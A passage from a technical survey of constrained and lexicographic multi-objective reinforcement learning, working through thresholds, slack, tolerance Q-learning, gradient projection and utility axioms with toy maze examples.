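In all these methods, a surplus in one run can make up for a shortfall in another. This suits a monthly energy budget, but not a robot that runs out of battery on every second trip, even if it finishes the others with half its charge left. In Safe RLHF, a limit on average cost can likewise permit some harmful answers if the others are harmless enough.

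Geibel distinguishes a limit on the expected total from a limit on the probability that a single run exceeds a given amount. The strictest version allows no exceptions. In the maze, three readings of "at least 0.4 carrots" lead to three different policies:

| Requirement | Best policy | Average hay |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Place 1 in a third of runs, otherwise place 3 | 0.733 |
| In at least 90% of runs | Place 1 in a tenth of runs, otherwise place 4 | 0.73 |
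| In every run | Place 4 | 0.7 |

Randomising can't help when a limit must hold in every run, so Mannor and Shimkin's objection to the 1998 method doesn't apply to such limits. Place 4 is also useful under the 90% rule, although the best policy for a limit on the average never includes it.

A limit on a probability can sometimes be expressed as a limit on an average cost, which fits the ordinary framework. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a crash. If the agent receives a cost of 1 on entering such a state, and the run then ends, its expected undiscounted cost equals this probability.

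Limiting risk is harder when it depends on a total cost that builds up over many steps. Dolgov and Durfee used Markov's inequality, which implies that a cost that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a limit if its average is at most 5% of that limit. This rule is safe but very cautious. It would forbid a policy whose total cost is always exactly half the limit, even though that policy never exceeds it.

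An exact method must include the running total in the state, as Peng and colleagues did for nonlinear scores. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006) shows that a problem in which a discounted loss must never exceed a given value can be converted into an ordinary MDP and solved by dynamic programming. Yu and colleagues describe a similar method by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit. Yu and colleagues' own penalty grows at a limited rate, so it controls the total violation over time but can't rule out a bad run.

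In Geibel's comparison, the agent that stored its past costs did worst of the four, because it needed a larger table and grouping costs into ranges introduced errors.

McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a still stricter rule, under which the agent may never exceed its budget. This differs from a limit on the final total when the agent can recover some of the budget. A robot that uses 12 units of energy and then recharges 4 has a final total of 8, but a 10-unit battery would have run out before the recharge. They prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal if it takes into account the costs incurred so far, and that an agent can find such a policy efficiently in problems of moderate size if the costs don't have too many digits.

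## Later lexicographic methods: thresholds, slack and gradient training

A constrained MDP needs limits chosen in advance, and if they are too strict, no policy meets them. A lexicographic order avoids this problem because the agent does as well as it can on the first objective. But later objectives matter only when actions tie on the earlier ones, and noisy estimates almost never tie exactly, so an agent that learns from experience mostly ignores every objective after the first.

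Later methods therefore treat more values as equal. With a threshold, all amounts above a certain level count the same. With slack, the agent may give up a stated amount of a higher-priority objective to gain on a lower one. Both give the lower-priority objectives some influence, but neither fits easily into a calculation that works one state at a time.

### The cap on the ass's food

The 1998 paper already contained a threshold, the survival level above which extra food for the ass no longer counts. Gabor and colleagues used this cap to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained lexicographic one. If the ass needs 0.4 units of food per step, the threshold is a discounted total of 0.4/(1 − γ), which is 4 when γ = 0.9.

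The conversion works if one applies the cap once, to the total. An agent that calculates its values recursively has to apply it at every step:

food(s, a) = min( 4, r + min( 4, γ · expected food(s′) ) )

Peter Geibel pointed out a problem with the conversion, and Gabor and colleagues revised the paper in 2004. The revised version describes the recursion only as a lower bound on the capped total and warns that the method may lose the optimal solutions. Geibel later compared the recursion with other constrained methods.

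Suppose an action brings no food at once and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 units or a state worth 0. Its true value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is enough. But the recursion caps the 10 at 4 before averaging, so it calculates 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and rejects the action. If another action leads for certain to a state worth 3, the recursion gives it 2.7 and ranks it higher, although 2.7 is too little to live on.

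The problem arises even without chance. A plate worth 5 units that is one step away has a true value of 4.5, but the recursion gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. No action that brings no food immediately can reach 4 in this recursion. So whenever the ass has to walk to its food, it chooses by food alone and ignores the thefts, except to break an exact tie. The error is on the safe side, because any policy that the recursion values at the full 4 does bring enough food.

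### Thresholded Q-learning

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, or TLQ, became the common name for methods of this kind. The agent keeps a vector of Q-values for each action. When it chooses, it cuts off every component except the last at its threshold and compares the results lexicographically. In the maze, with carrot first, a threshold of 0.4, and hay second, the comparison looks like this:

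| Place | Carrot | Carrot up to 0.4 | Hay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Places 2, 3 and 4 tie on carrot, so the animal goes to place 4, which has the most hay of the three. No weighted sum would send it there. Thresholds of 0, 0.6 and 1 send it to places 1, 3 and 2 respectively, so a designer can obtain every deterministic policy on the front by varying the threshold. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues showed experimentally that TLQ far outperforms weighted sums on fronts like the one in Deep Sea Treasure, where most solutions lie in the parts that weighted sums miss.

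Some versions store uncapped values and apply the threshold only when choosing an action. This removes the error in the recursion for the ass example, because 4.5 is no longer capped, but three other difficulties remain.

#### Rewards along the way

The first problem arises when the capped objective collects rewards during the run. Suppose the submarine must reach the largest treasure it can within 14 steps. From the start, the best choice is the treasure worth 50. After five moves to the right, however, the treasure worth 124 is exactly 14 steps away. The Q-values count only the remaining steps, so this treasure now passes the threshold, and the submarine goes for it, arriving after 19 steps in total. Vamplew and colleagues found that weighted sums did better than TLQ in tasks of this kind. An agent can avoid the mistake if its state includes the rewards received so far, as in Peng and colleagues'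 method.

#### Goals and detours

Tercan and Prabhu found a second failure in an ordinary task, where a robot's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose the direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a clean detour takes four. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, the threshold is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first step of the direct route then has a value of 0.9, and the first step of the detour has a value of about 0.73. Neither value reaches the threshold, so the robot chooses the higher one and crosses the bad tile. Only the last step into the goal meets the threshold, and by then the second objective can no longer affect the route.

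Without discounting, both routes are worth 1 and tie. Waiting in a clean corner is also worth 1, because the robot could still go to the goal later, so nothing makes it set off. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either. With uncapped values, γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, every move that leaves the robot within six steps of the goal meets the threshold, so the robot can circle near the goal forever. This problem did not show up in Deep Sea Treasure because the second objective there is to save time, which by itself makes the submarine finish.

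#### Chance events elsewhere in the run

The third difficulty concerns averages over many runs. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, studied it with a task called Space Traders. A ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can fly directly, take a slower and safer indirect route, or teleport, which is the riskiest option. At least 88% of all trips should succeed, and the ship should be as fast as possible within that limit. The best of the nine deterministic policies is to fly out directly and return indirectly.

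TLQ found this policy in one run out of 20, even though the tested version kept track of earlier rewards. At planet B, the direct and indirect returns both have a success rate above 88%, so the agent takes the faster one. It does this however dangerous the outward leg was, because an agent at planet B has already survived that leg. Flying directly both ways succeeds too rarely, so the agent takes the safe route out and ends up with a slower policy than necessary. The right choice at B depends on how often trips fail before reaching it, and a Q-value at B contains no information about that. In the constrained MDP with two rooms, the right action in one room likewise depended on how often runs started in the other.

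In the other 19 runs, the agent mostly settled on the safe route out and the direct way back, but sometimes on policies that missed the 88%. Ding and colleagues traced this to noise in the Q-values. When they let the learning rate fall to zero during training, the noise decreased and all 20 runs ended with the same wrong policy.

Ding and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first added a penalty of 1 for every failed trip and adjusted the threshold to match, and all 20 runs found the best policy. The penalty gives the agent at B information about how risky the way there was. But when they added one more state to the outward leg, so that the failure came a step after the decision, the agent went back to the wrong policy. In the second repair, the agent estimates how often it reaches each state and what it earns in runs that miss that state, then judges each action by the average over all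 runs. A direct outward flight succeeds 90% of the time, so after one, every success rate at B shrinks by a tenth and the direct return no longer meets the threshold. This version also found the best policy in all 20 runs on the original task.

#### Noise and value interference

Noise does more damage under a threshold than under a weighted sum. If an error of 0.5 in a weighted score makes the agent choose the wrong action, the agent loses at most 0.5. Ding and colleagues give an example with a threshold, in which one action has the value (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). The score is the second component, minus 100 if the first component does not exceed 8.8 (the paper prints 0.88, evidently a slip). An error of 0.5 makes the second action appear to pass the threshold, so the agent chooses it for its score of 6. Its true score is −94, while the first action would have scored 5.

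Averaging causes another kind of error. Suppose a trapdoor drops the guinea pig at place 1 or place 2 with equal probability. The Q-value for stepping on it is [0.5, 0.5], which passes a carrot threshold of 0.4. If the animal needs its carrots in every run, the trapdoor shouldn't pass, because half the runs bring none. The agent learns the mean of several vectors, and a nonlinear rule may judge that mean quite differently from the individual outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues named this effect value interference in 2024.

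An agent can cause this by itself if noise near a threshold keeps changing which action looks best at a junction. The entries for the corridor then become a blend of two policies, and the agent may end up following neither. Ding and colleagues used tables, where all the noise comes from randomness in the task. They expect neural networks to make the problem worse by adding errors.

### Slack

A threshold is the minimum acceptable outcome, while slack is how much worse than the best an outcome may be. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. A designer can set a slack without knowing what is attainable, and some policy will always satisfy it.

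*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added slack to value iteration for an agent that knows all the probabilities. The algorithm first runs value iteration on the most important objective until the values settle. In each state, it then keeps every action whose value is within a margin η of the best. It runs value iteration on the second objective with only those actions, and repeats the process for the remaining objectives in order of importance.

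The margin has to be smaller than the total slack δ, because the agent can use it again at every step. If it loses η at each step forever, the discounted loss is η/(1 − γ). Wray and colleagues therefore set

η = (1 − γ) · δ

and prove that the total loss on an objective, compared with the best that the remaining actions allow, is then never more than δ.

#### Priorities that depend on the state

In their model, the order of the objectives may differ between groups of states. For example, in a car that can drive itself on main roads, an attentive driver mainly wants to save time, while a tired one mainly wants to avoid driving by hand, even if the trip takes longer. The algorithm updates one group of states while holding the values of the other fixed, then swaps, and repeats until nothing changes.

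This may never happen, because a change in the attentive states alters the rewards expected from the tired states, which may change the choices there and in turn alter the attentive states. Wray and colleagues prove convergence only by assuming that the group with the largest remaining error settles first and then stays fixed. They suggest that this can hold when one group contains the goal, because the other group's values depend on it. The problem doesn't arise when all states share a single order.

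They tested the algorithm on street maps of ten cities, with a slack of 10 seconds of expected travel time and a probability of 0.1 that an attentive driver becomes tired. In their Boston example, the car takes the direct route while the driver is attentive and a longer one that it can drive by itself once the driver is tired. For a map of New York with 3,608 states, the lexicographic calculation took 16,219 seconds, compared with 14,522 for a weighted sum, but in Austin it took over four times as long as the weighted sum. Running the New York calculation on a graphics card reduced its time to 526 seconds.

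#### What local slack does not guarantee

The rule for η protects the higher objective, but it can leave most of the slack unused. Suppose the guinea pig puts hay first, with a total slack of 0.3, and carrot second. It should accept place 4, which has 0.7 units of hay. With γ = 0.9, however, the margin at the junction is only 0.03. Places 3 and 4 fall far outside it, so the animal goes to place 1 and gets no carrot. The formula reserves nine tenths of the slack for later decisions, although this maze has no later decisions. For the car, with a slack of 10 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, the margin would be a tenth of a second per junction.

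Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the bound in practice. But if the animal may lose 0.3 at each junction, it can lose far more over a run with several junctions. No fixed margin suits every task, because the right one depends on how many decisions involve a real sacrifice.

Later in 2015, Luis Pineda, Kyle Wray and Shlomo Zilberstein showed that local margins can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one within the total slack, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). In the maze, the animal would still go to place 1 even if place 4 held 400 carrots.

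Their alternative was to solve a series of constrained MDPs. The first step finds the most hay that any policy can get, which is 1. The second maximises carrot while requiring at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 units of hay on average. A third objective would add a step with a similar limit on carrot. Each step is an ordinary linear program, and its limits can always be met because they come from the previous step's result.

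The solution may have to randomise, as in any constrained MDP. Here it again chooses place 3 in three runs out of four and place 1 otherwise, which yields 0.7 units of hay and 0.45 carrots, more than place 4 does. Value iteration with slack can't find this mixture, whatever the slack, because it returns deterministic policies. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard here.

Miura and colleagues sped up the series of linear programs with a search that considers only states the agent might plausibly visit. In simulated rescue missions on a five-by-five grid, with at least about 89 million possible states, the plain linear program solved none of the instances within an hour. The search solved between 17 and 28 out of 30, depending on the setting, and generated about 3,000 to 11,000 states on average. On one of three racetracks, it generated more than half of the states and had little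 or no advantage, except with the largest slack.

They also observed that more slack doesn't always help every lower objective. If the animal is allowed to give up more hay, it can get more carrot. This raises the minimum amount of carrot required in the next step, which may leave less room for a third objective.

Tercan and Prabhu describe a similar series for thresholds. If the agent can meet all the thresholds together, their order makes no difference, and the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP. If the thresholds conflict, their order determines which one the agent gives up. Suppose the animal should get 0.6 carrots and 0.65 units of hay but has to choose a single place, and no place has enough of both. It goes to place 3 if carrots come first and to place 4 if hay comes first.

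### Q-learning with a tolerance

The methods for slack need a known model. For a learning agent, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, gives two families of algorithms. The first uses the 1998 update rule, except that the agent treats actions as tied if their values differ by no more than a tolerance τ. Setting τ = 0 gives the original rule. With τ = 0.05, two routes with hay estimates of 1.00 and 0.97 tie, and the agent chooses between them by their carrot estimates. This solves the problem of noisy estimates described at the start of this section.

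Skalse and colleagues also prove the convergence result that the 1998 paper only sketched. For a finite problem with bounded rewards, the values converge to those of a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rates decrease at a suitable rate, and τ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state. Taken literally, the last condition rules out every problem with an exact tie, because the smallest difference is then zero. But the second objective matters only when there are ties, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference.

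Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows that difference before learning. They therefore prove a weaker result that holds for any tolerance τ. In the long run, the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.5, by the same sum as in the rule for slack.

The guarantee stops at the second objective because a tolerance on the first can lead to a large loss on the third. Suppose one action is worth (1, 0, 100) and another (0.99, 1, 0). Under strict priority, the agent picks the first action. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two tie on the first objective, so the agent picks the second action, gaining 1 on the second objective and losing 100 on the third.

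The right size for a fixed tolerance also depends on the scale of the rewards. If someone multiplies every hay reward by 100, a tolerance of 0.05 becomes far too strict. Skalse and colleagues suggest using a percentage of the best value instead, letting the tolerance shrink during training, or storing the values with fewer digits so that rounding removes small differences.

### Training the policy by gradients

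Q-learning picks the best action by comparing all of them, which is impossible when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by using a policy that is a function with parameters θ, often a neural network. The agent estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change in θ raises the total reward fastest, and adjusts θ slightly in that direction.

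The second family of algorithms by Skalse and colleagues does this for several objectives. The agent first trains the policy for hay. When the amount of hay stops rising, at a level k, the agent trains the policy for carrots on condition that the hay stays above k − τ. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition. In practice both stages run at the same time, and the update for two objectives is

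θ ← θ + (β₁ + λβ₂) · gradient of hay + β₂ · gradient of carrot

The step size β₂ shrinks much faster than β₁, so hay has largely settled before carrot has much effect. Whenever hay drops below k − τ, λ rises and pushes it back up. The update is a weighted sum of gradients whose weights change during training, so it is easy to add to existing software. The designer doesn't have to set a threshold, because the agent finds k itself.

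Skalse and colleagues prove that this scheme inherits the guarantees of the method it builds on. With a basic actor-critic method, it converges to a policy that no small change can improve in the lexicographic sense, though a very different policy might be better. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy, they prove that it converges to within some error of the global optimum. The conditions for this result include two-layer networks with random starting weights, and the error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide, which no real network is.

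#### Tests against constrained methods

In a first test, on sets of 30 random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions each, learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards. In a second test, each algorithm had ten runs on three tasks with a safety cost and a reward. The lexicographic algorithms had to minimise the cost first. Three constrained methods were given limits instead: reward-constrained policy optimisation, a method that steers the average reward vector into a convex set, and an actor-critic method that limits the probability of a high cost.

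In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a penalty if the cart leaves a safe zone. All the methods except the one with a limit on probability learned to be fairly safe. Of these, lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network earned the most reward, about as much as methods that ignored the penalty. The two lexicographic gradient methods reduced the penalty further and earned the least reward.

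The second task is a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten goes in a random direction. Lexicographic Q-learning was the safest method but earned no reward. Strict priority can lead to this result because, when every route to the goal carries some risk, avoiding the unsafe squares comes first, however large the reward. The lexicographic gradient methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. Skalse and colleagues count this in favour of the gradient methods, but by the order of priority they had set, lexicographic Q-learning did better. The gradient methods earned that reward partly because they had not minimised the cost.

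In the third task, a car crosses a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm learned to collide less often than a car that acts at random, but the algorithms did learn to arrive more often. The lexicographic actor-critic method and reward-constrained policy optimisation did best among the methods that considered the cost. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. This is a doubtful advantage when the first objective is safety, because an agent that can't learn to drive safely should perhaps not drive at all.

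The constrained and lexicographic methods had different objectives, so the comparison can't show which algorithms learn better in general. It does show a practical benefit of the lexicographic formulation, since nobody had to know beforehand how safe an agent could be on these tasks. None of the lexicographic algorithms guarantees safety during training.

#### Projecting the gradients

These gradient methods don't allow thresholds, so they can't express the ass's wish for just enough food. Tercan and Prabhu designed a gradient method that does allow them. It optimizes the first objective that is still below its threshold. If a step would harm a more important objective that has already passed its threshold, the method changes the step's direction before taking it, to avoid the harm.

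Tercan and Prabhu turn the step until it is at right angles to the gradient of the satisfied objective, then slightly further, by an angle Δ, so that this objective rises a little. Without the extra turn, the objective would neither rise nor fall at first, but because the step has a certain length and the surface is curved, it would usually end lower, like a step straight ahead on the side of a round hill. If no direction suits all the objectives, training stops.

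The method evaluates a policy by its total reward from the start of a run, so it avoids TLQ's problems with values calculated state by state. On a maze where the robot should first avoid bad tiles and then save time, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. On the task that TLQ can't solve, where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles second, 4 of 10 did. The task is therefore solvable, but a method that fails more often than it succeeds in a small maze isn't ready for most other problems. In a third test, the agent looked for one particular fruit in a tree with five levels of branches, with six nutrients as objectives. TLQ and steps at exact right angles both failed, but the method succeeded with a suitable positive Δ.

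*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) also applies slack to gradient training. A robot's customers rank tasks, such as reaching a place, watching one room and staying out of another, and state how much performance on one task they would give up to improve the next.

### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

*LPPG-RL* addresses a practical weakness in the gradient methods of Skalse and colleagues and of Tercan and Prabhu. Their tolerances and thresholds depend on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to know that size or try many settings. *LPPG-RL* also projects gradients, but it finds a direction acceptable to all the more important objectives together. It uses a variant of Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one condition after another, with corrections, until the result satisfies them all. Instead of hand-set thresholds, it uses extra exploration for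 the separate subtasks to balance their progress.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) returns to value iteration with a small tolerance, but measures the first objective by the worst single step of a run instead of the sum over all steps. A robot could minimise the greatest danger it faces and then the length of its route. The state has to include the worst cost so far, because a robot that has already passed a spot with danger 5 loses nothing by passing one with danger 4, while a robot that has met only danger 2 should avoid it. Such costs suit a lexicographic order well because all routes with the same worst spot tie exactly on the first objective, so the second can decide between them.

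Other researchers study the simplest case, a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and only the payoffs are uncertain. The maze would be a bandit problem if the amounts of food at the four places varied from run to run. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) combines the goal of losing as little as possible on each objective during learning with that of identifying the lexicographically best option. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to options described by matrices.

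*EvoIdeator* (2026) also uses lexicographic rewards, in this case to train a language model to improve scientific ideas. It scores each idea on nine yes-or-no items, of which five are primary, such as feasibility, and four are secondary. The paper cites Gabor and colleagues for the principle that primary objectives come first, and then combines the items into one number. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets.

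This formula does not produce the intended order. An idea that meets all nine items gets 5 points, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets 7. A model that maximises the printed formula would therefore learn to leave two primary items unmet. Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have put the primary items first, because all four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

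## Which preferences each formulation can express

The guinea pig's owner may say that no number of carrots makes up for lost hay, or that the animal needs 0.4 carrots on average. A weighted sum can't express either preference exactly. Economists can compare such preferences without referring to any learning algorithm. They look at a person's choices between lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability, and ask what formula could describe those choices. In the maze, every randomised policy is a lottery over the four places.

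### The four axioms

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for rational choices between lotteries. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate them for agents that act over many steps:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
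- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Gabor and colleagues required the first two axioms, completeness and transitivity, of any comparison between policies.

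A weighted sum is a utility of this kind. With equal weights, places 3, 4 and 1 score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, so an even chance of places 3 and 1 is exactly as good as place 4. The other formulations each violate at least one axiom:

| | Completeness | Transitivity | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto dominance | no | yes | yes | only in a modified form |
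| Lexicographic order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Limit on an average | yes | yes | no | no |

(The last row assumes that the animal ranks policies that miss the limit by how much carrot they bring.)

Pareto dominance leaves places 3 and 4 unranked, which is different from indifference. An indifferent animal would prefer place 4 if it had a little more food. Under Pareto dominance, raising place 4 to [0.71, 0.41] still leaves the two places unranked, because place 3 has more carrot. A mixture almost never has exactly the same amounts of both foods as a third option, so theorists replace the continuity axiom with a condition about limits of sequences. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) studies when incomplete preferences of this kind correspond to a set of utility functions, so that one lottery ranks above another only if all the functions agree. For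 Pareto dominance in the maze, the two functions are the amount of hay and the amount of carrot.

### Limits on an average and the independence axiom

Suppose the animal must average at least 0.4 carrots and should otherwise eat as much hay as possible.

| Policy | Hay | Carrot | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| Place 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Places 3 and 2, half the runs each | 0.3 | 0.8 | yes |
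| Places 1 and 2, half the runs each | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Place 3 beats place 1, because place 1 does not meet the limit. By independence, mixing each of them evenly with place 2 should not change the ranking. But the mixture of places 1 and 2 does meet the limit, because the carrots that the animal eats at place 2 make up for the runs at place 1, where it eats none. The mixture of places 3 and 2 also meets the limit but has less hay, so the ranking reverses.

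Dynamic programming needs independence because it chooses an action in each state regardless of what happens elsewhere. Without independence, it can't solve the constrained problem with two rooms. The trading ship at planet B chose the wrong way back for the same reason.

The limit also violates continuity. Place 4 is better than place 3, which is better than place 1, so continuity requires some mixture of places 4 and 1 to be exactly as good as place 3. But place 4 has exactly 0.4 carrots, so mixing in any chance of place 1 breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than place 3. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as place 3.

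### Lexicographic utilities

An animal that puts hay first violates only continuity. It ranks place 1 above place 4 and place 4 above place 3. A mixture of place 1 in a quarter of runs and place 3 in the rest has 0.7 hay, the same as place 4, but more carrot, so the animal prefers the mixture. With any smaller share of place 1, the mixture has less hay and the animal prefers place 4, so its preference switches without passing through indifference.

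Independence still holds, because mixing two options with the same third one shrinks all the differences between them by the same factor, so no difference changes sign and ties remain ties. For example, place 1 has 0.3 more units of hay than place 4, and mixing each evenly with place 2 reduces the difference to 0.15.

According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfy the first three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) exactly when a list of utilities can describe them, with the averages compared in lexicographic order. So if preferences satisfy these three axioms but violate continuity, no single utility can describe them, and they must have a lexicographic structure.

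The theorem does not specify the length of the list, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* treats finite lists as a separate case. A forum essay, *VNM expected utility theory*, suggests keeping a single number that describes only the strongest preferences at stake. For an animal that puts hay first, the number would be the amount of hay. "Indifference" between two places would then mean only that the animal wouldn't give up any chance of hay to get one over the other.

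#### Safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues look for a simple condition under which a reward needs exactly two parts. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Preferences then have a two-part utility if the first three axioms hold in general, continuity holds among safe lotteries, and the person prefers some safe outcomes to others. The unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and each safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. The first part of a lottery's average utility is therefore minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

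For tasks with many steps they add an axiom called memorylessness: an event in the past either leaves the preferences over what follows unchanged or makes everything that follows irrelevant. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ, neither of which has to be safe in the long run, then has a recursive form. Unless e ends the run, it is

u(e, τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ) )

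Here r(e) is the event's reward and γ(e) its discount factor. Suppose the animal eats one unit of food now, and then either meets a cat, with probability 0.1, or eats two more units and finishes. What follows the first meal has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 2) = (−0.1, 1.8). With γ = 0.9, the whole run has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.8) = (−0.1, 2.52). The first meal counts for only 0.9 because all runs that end with the cat are equally bad, whatever the animal ate before. The 1998 convergence argument required each component to depend only on its own future values. Here the second component also depends on the first, but the first doesn't depend on the second, so an agent can work out the risks before the rewards.

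Shakerinava and colleagues also state a general theorem for lists of utilities of any finite length, but it needs a further assumption. Suppose each door an animal passes makes all later food infinitely less important than all the food before it. These preferences satisfy the first three axioms and memorylessness, but no finite list of utilities can describe them if the number of doors is unlimited. This problem does not affect the two-part result.

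#### One policy for every start

In a finite lexicographic problem whose discount factors are all below 1, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is the best from every starting state. As in the 1998 theory, it takes the highest-ranked action in each state. A constrained problem may have no such policy, as the example with two rooms showed, and may require the agent to randomise. The researchers attribute this difference to independence, which lexicographic problems satisfy and constrained ones don't. Continuity isn't needed to guarantee such a policy.

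The theorem doesn't directly cover the paper's safety-first utility, in which the probability of disaster has a discount factor of exactly 1. A designer could lower this to 0.9, but a disaster after ten steps would then count for only about a third as much as an immediate one, and the agent would gain by postponing disasters. The problem disappears in tasks with a fixed last step, because one can work backwards from the end. The paper's example is such a task, with four steps and a 10% risk of disaster on leaving certain squares. From one square, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both sides are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward.

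### When one formulation can replace another

A fixed finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between them on the first objective and a largest difference on the second. A weighted sum reproduces their lexicographic order if the ratio of the weights is greater than the largest difference divided by the smallest. In the maze with hay first, these differences are 1 carrot and 0.1 units of hay, so any ratio above 10 is enough. (A ratio just above 2 also works, because the extreme differences don't occur between the same two places.)

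The required ratio between the weights depends on the problem. If one policy is better by 0.001 on the first objective and another is better by 1 on the second, the ratio must exceed 1,000 for the first policy to score higher. Discounting can make such differences tiny in long tasks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps instead of 101 is worth only about 0.0000027 more, so the ratio must be about 376,000 for that difference to outweigh 1 unit of the second objective. A learning agent then has to estimate the first objective very precisely, because the weight also multiplies its errors.

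No ratio reproduces the order of all randomised policies. For example, an animal that goes to place 1 in 24.9% of runs and to place 3 otherwise gets, on average, 0.6996 units of hay and 0.4506 units of carrot. Place 4 gives 0.0004 more hay but 0.0506 less carrot. At a ratio of 100, the extra hay is worth only 0.04 units of carrot, so the weighted sum wrongly ranks place 4 lower. A larger ratio fixes this pair, but the same mistake occurs between policies with closer amounts of hay. The weighted sum still correctly picks place 1 as the best policy at any ratio above 1.5.

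Designers sometimes want one reward to override another only when it differs by a large amount. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which look up documents to answer questions, on a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always ranks above a completely wrong one. But an answer that scores 0.6 with full retrieval progress gets 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.8 with no progress. Before training, the researchers therefore tried several weights on 3,840 recorded runs to see how often the progress bonus reversed the ranking by answer score.

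A constraint can also replace a lexicographic order if the limit equals the best attainable value. For example, requiring 1 unit of hay leaves only place 1. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the formulations on a robot that can take a short path through a dangerous area or a longer one around it. With a lexicographic order, the robot goes around. With a fixed penalty on danger, it cuts through part of the area to save time. With a limit on danger, it does one or the other, depending on the limit. A limit of zero gives the lexicographic solution, as long as some path avoids the danger.

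A single reward can also express preferences that no weighted sum of the original rewards can. If the owner gives the animal 1 point for place 4 and nothing elsewhere, ordinary reinforcement learning sends it there, although no weighted sum of hay and carrot would. More generally, a nonlinear score applied to each run separately satisfies all four axioms, since the average score is itself an average utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can turn any such utility into rewards by giving the agent, at each step, the latest increase in the utility of its history. This reward depends on the past, so the agent has to keep its running totals in the state, as in Peng and colleagues' method.

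### The dispute over a single reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes two readings of it. The weaker is that researchers will make the fastest progress by concentrating on single-objective problems for now. Constrained problems are evidence against the stronger reading, which is that a single reward is enough for any problem.

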